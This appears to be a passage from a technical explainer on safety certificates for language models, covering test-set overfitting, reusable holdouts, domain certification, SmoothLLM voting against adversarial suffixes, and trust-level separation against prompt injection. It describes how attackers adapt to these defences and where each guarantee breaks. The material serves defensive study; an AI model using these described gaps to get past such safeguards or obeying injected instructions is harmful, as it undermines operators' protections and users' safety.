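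The 1993 paper also explains how a failed campaign can still do harm. An attacker who has tried most of the possible passwords has learned something valuable and could sell the list of wrong guesses to someone else. Littlewood and colleagues ask whether cooperating attackers could do better than independent ones by dividing different approaches among themselves. If so, a test with 60 isolated teams would underestimate what 60 cooperating teams could achieve with the same total effort.

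### Developers who tune against the test set

Developers can also invalidate a certificate without hostile intent. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of ordinary prompts, and a test of 3,000 prompts finds 30 failures. The developer adds a rule that blocks exactly those 30 prompts and repeats the test. The assistant now passes on every prompt and gets a certified failure rate of 0.1%, although its failure rate on new prompts is still about 1%. Ordinary tuning is less crude, but it can also fit a system to the test prompts.

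If the developer prepares all the candidate versions before the test, they can keep the guarantee valid by dividing the permitted error among the versions, as Jawad and colleagues did for their guardrail instructions. With 20 versions and 3,000 prompts, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate of a version with no observed failures from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The 0.2% bound also holds when a developer revises the system after each test, provided the developer learns only whether a version passed all 3,000 prompts, stops at the first version that does, and tries at most 20 versions. Under these conditions, the only test result available to guide a revision is that every earlier version failed, so the sequence of versions can be treated as fixed in advance. The developer never sees which prompts failed and therefore needs a separate set of prompts for debugging.

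The *reusable holdout*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, allows more informative feedback. It relies on differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that replacing any one item in the data barely changes the probability of any answer. A developer can use these answers to improve the system but can't learn enough about individual prompts to tailor the system to them.

Woodruff and Zhou state a theorem that supports this approach. Two parameters, ε and δ, limit how much the developer's final choice can depend on any single test prompt. If the n prompts are independent draws and

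n ≥ (1/ε²) · ln(2ε/δ),

then the failure rate on the test set differs from the true rate by 10ε or more with probability below δ/ε.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. For accuracy within one percentage point at 95% confidence (ε = 0.001, δ = 0.00005), the theorem requires about 3.7 million prompts, while a standard inequality for a single version fixed in advance requires only 18,400. With 3,000 prompts, the theorem guarantees accuracy only to within 35 percentage points. The theorem has to cover the worst possible developer, so normal tuning will usually cause much less error than the bound allows.

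Each answer also uses up some of the privacy allowance, so the developer eventually needs new prompts. A developer who can easily generate test prompts may prefer to draw a fresh set for every version, while still dividing the permitted error among the versions. In either case, the test prompts must be independent draws from the operational profile. The reusable holdout protects a certificate against adaptation by the developer but not by users.

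### A limit on every response

All the guarantees so far depend on a sample of conversations, campaigns or prompts. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a method that limits the probability of a response for every possible prompt. The method is meant for assistants with a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions.

The system uses two language models. A capable general model, L, reads the user's prompt x and proposes a response y. A small guide model, G, has learned only from texts on the permitted subject and never sees the prompt. If N is the length of the response in tokens (words or word fragments), the system accepts it only when

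log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where k sets how strict the rule is. A response that L finds likely and G finds very unlikely is probably off the subject, so the system rejects it and asks L for another. After T rejections it declines to answer.

The probability that the complete system gives response y is then at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y).

In each round, the system can return y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the chance of returning y in that round is also at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With up to T rounds, the chance of returning y at least once is at most T times this bound. The bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't raise it by finding a better one.

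Suppose a response has 20 tokens, k is 3 and T is 1. If G gives each token a probability of 1%, the bound is about 10^−22, and even a billion attempts would almost certainly not produce this response. If G gives each token 20%, as it might for a normal health answer, the bound is above 1, so it restricts nothing.

The bound applies to one exact response, while an attacker will usually accept any wording of the dangerous content. With ten choices at each of the 20 positions, there would be 10^20 wordings, and their bounds would add up to about 1%. With 20 choices at each position, the total would exceed 100%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total over all unwanted responses. They instead report the largest bound within a finite collection of examples, so the result again depends on which examples are chosen.

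The difference affects one of the paper's own examples, a service that handles ten requests per second and whose operator would tolerate an unwanted response from a test collection once a year. The paper recommends a limit of about 10^−9. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so a single response at that limit would appear less than once a year. But if the collection contains 1,000 responses, the certificate allows up to 315 appearances a year in total.

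The method also rejects good answers. On a medical benchmark, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10^−5 for each unwanted response in the collection, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10^−10. The operator also has to train a guide model and may need several attempts per answer.

Dangerous answers on the permitted subject remain possible. G often can't distinguish a correct medical statement from a similar one with the opposite meaning. Because G isn't given the question, it may also accept a response that makes sense only in another context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that replies "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The guarantee would add little for a general-purpose assistant, since its permitted subjects include nearly everything.

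### Voting over altered prompts

A common attack appends a string of odd characters to a harmful request, and often fails if a few of those characters are changed. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, uses this weakness. It creates several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses.

The original certificate assumes that an attack string is *k-unstable*, meaning it always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption with attacks on two small models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The attack success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't drop to zero. For random single-character changes on Llama 2, the fitted curve levels off at 1.3%.

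They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. An attack string is (k, ε)-unstable if an altered copy with at least k changes in the string succeeds with probability at most ε. The chance that a single copy resists the attack is then at least

α = (1 − ε) · P(at least k characters of the string change).

In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, α is about 93%. Ten copies with a majority vote would stop the attack more than 99.9% of the time, above the paper's target of 95%.

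That figure requires ε to hold for each attack string separately, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from the average over many strings. An average of 5% could mean that one string in 20 always survives the changes and the others never do. Voting would then let that string through however many copies the operator used, because independent copies average out the randomness of the character changes but not the differences between attacks.

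The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't adapt to the altered copies while SmoothLLM processes a request. Between requests, an attacker can look for strings that still work when altered, or write a persuasive request in ordinary language, which keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors. Kumarappan and Mehrotra report that such attacks need a higher k. Their certificate is therefore conditional on the kind of attack used to produce the estimates, and it requires ten model calls for every request in the example.

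### Keeping authority outside the model

An AI agent's worst failures are often actions, such as sending a file or making a payment. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) puts the authority to act in ordinary program code, where the model can't override it.

The system assigns each input a trust level based on the channel it arrives through. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. An input can't raise its own level, whatever it contains. When the system combines inputs, the result takes the lowest level among them. The highest-ranking instruction determines the task, and the system allows an action only if the inputs that control it have a high enough level. If a web page contains an instruction to email a password, the page may influence what the model writes, but it can't trigger the email because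 its trust level is too low.

Since there are only a few trust levels, a program can check every case up to a given size. It checked 8,729 configurations of inputs and found none in which an untrusted input changed the task or authorised an action. The result also holds for any number of inputs, because adding an input can never raise the trust level of a combination.

If its assumptions hold, this proof establishes a failure rate of zero for every input, without relying on a test distribution or a confidence level. Shkolnikov also tried 12 unauthorised actions during adaptive attacks, and the system blocked them all, but even 12 independent tests would only support an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate.

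Those assumptions concern the parts around the model. The operator must be honest, the software must assign each input to the right channel, and the code that checks and carries out actions must work correctly and remain out of attackers' reach. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, even if its supplier has trained it to cooperate with attackers. But it makes the agent less flexible, since the agent can't take an action just because an email or a web page calls for it, even when doing so would be helpful.

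The proof does not cover the text that the model writes, so Shkolnikov relies there on two measures that can fail. The model first rewrites untrusted inputs as plain facts, without commands, and then receives them with labels showing how far to trust each one. On new test cases, the system resisted 94% of injected instructions, up from 27%, while the quality of normal answers fell by about 4%. Each untrusted channel requires an extra model call.

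The system resisted adaptive attackers in 87% of cases when they had ten attempts per scenario. With 30 scenarios per type of attack, the 95% interval runs from 70% to 95%, so it is unclear whether adaptation made a real difference. The attacker was also a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have succeeded more often. In one failure on the original test, the system was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters but followed the injected text and wrote a haiku instead.

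Some unwanted text, such as a haiku, is harmless, but a false claim in a summary may lead a reader to take an action that the agent itself could not. The system resisted planted false facts in 82% of cases with the defence and 67% without it, but the sample was too small to show that the improvement was real. For an assistant that must never give out weapon instructions, the text itself is the dangerous output, and the proved boundary does not prevent it.
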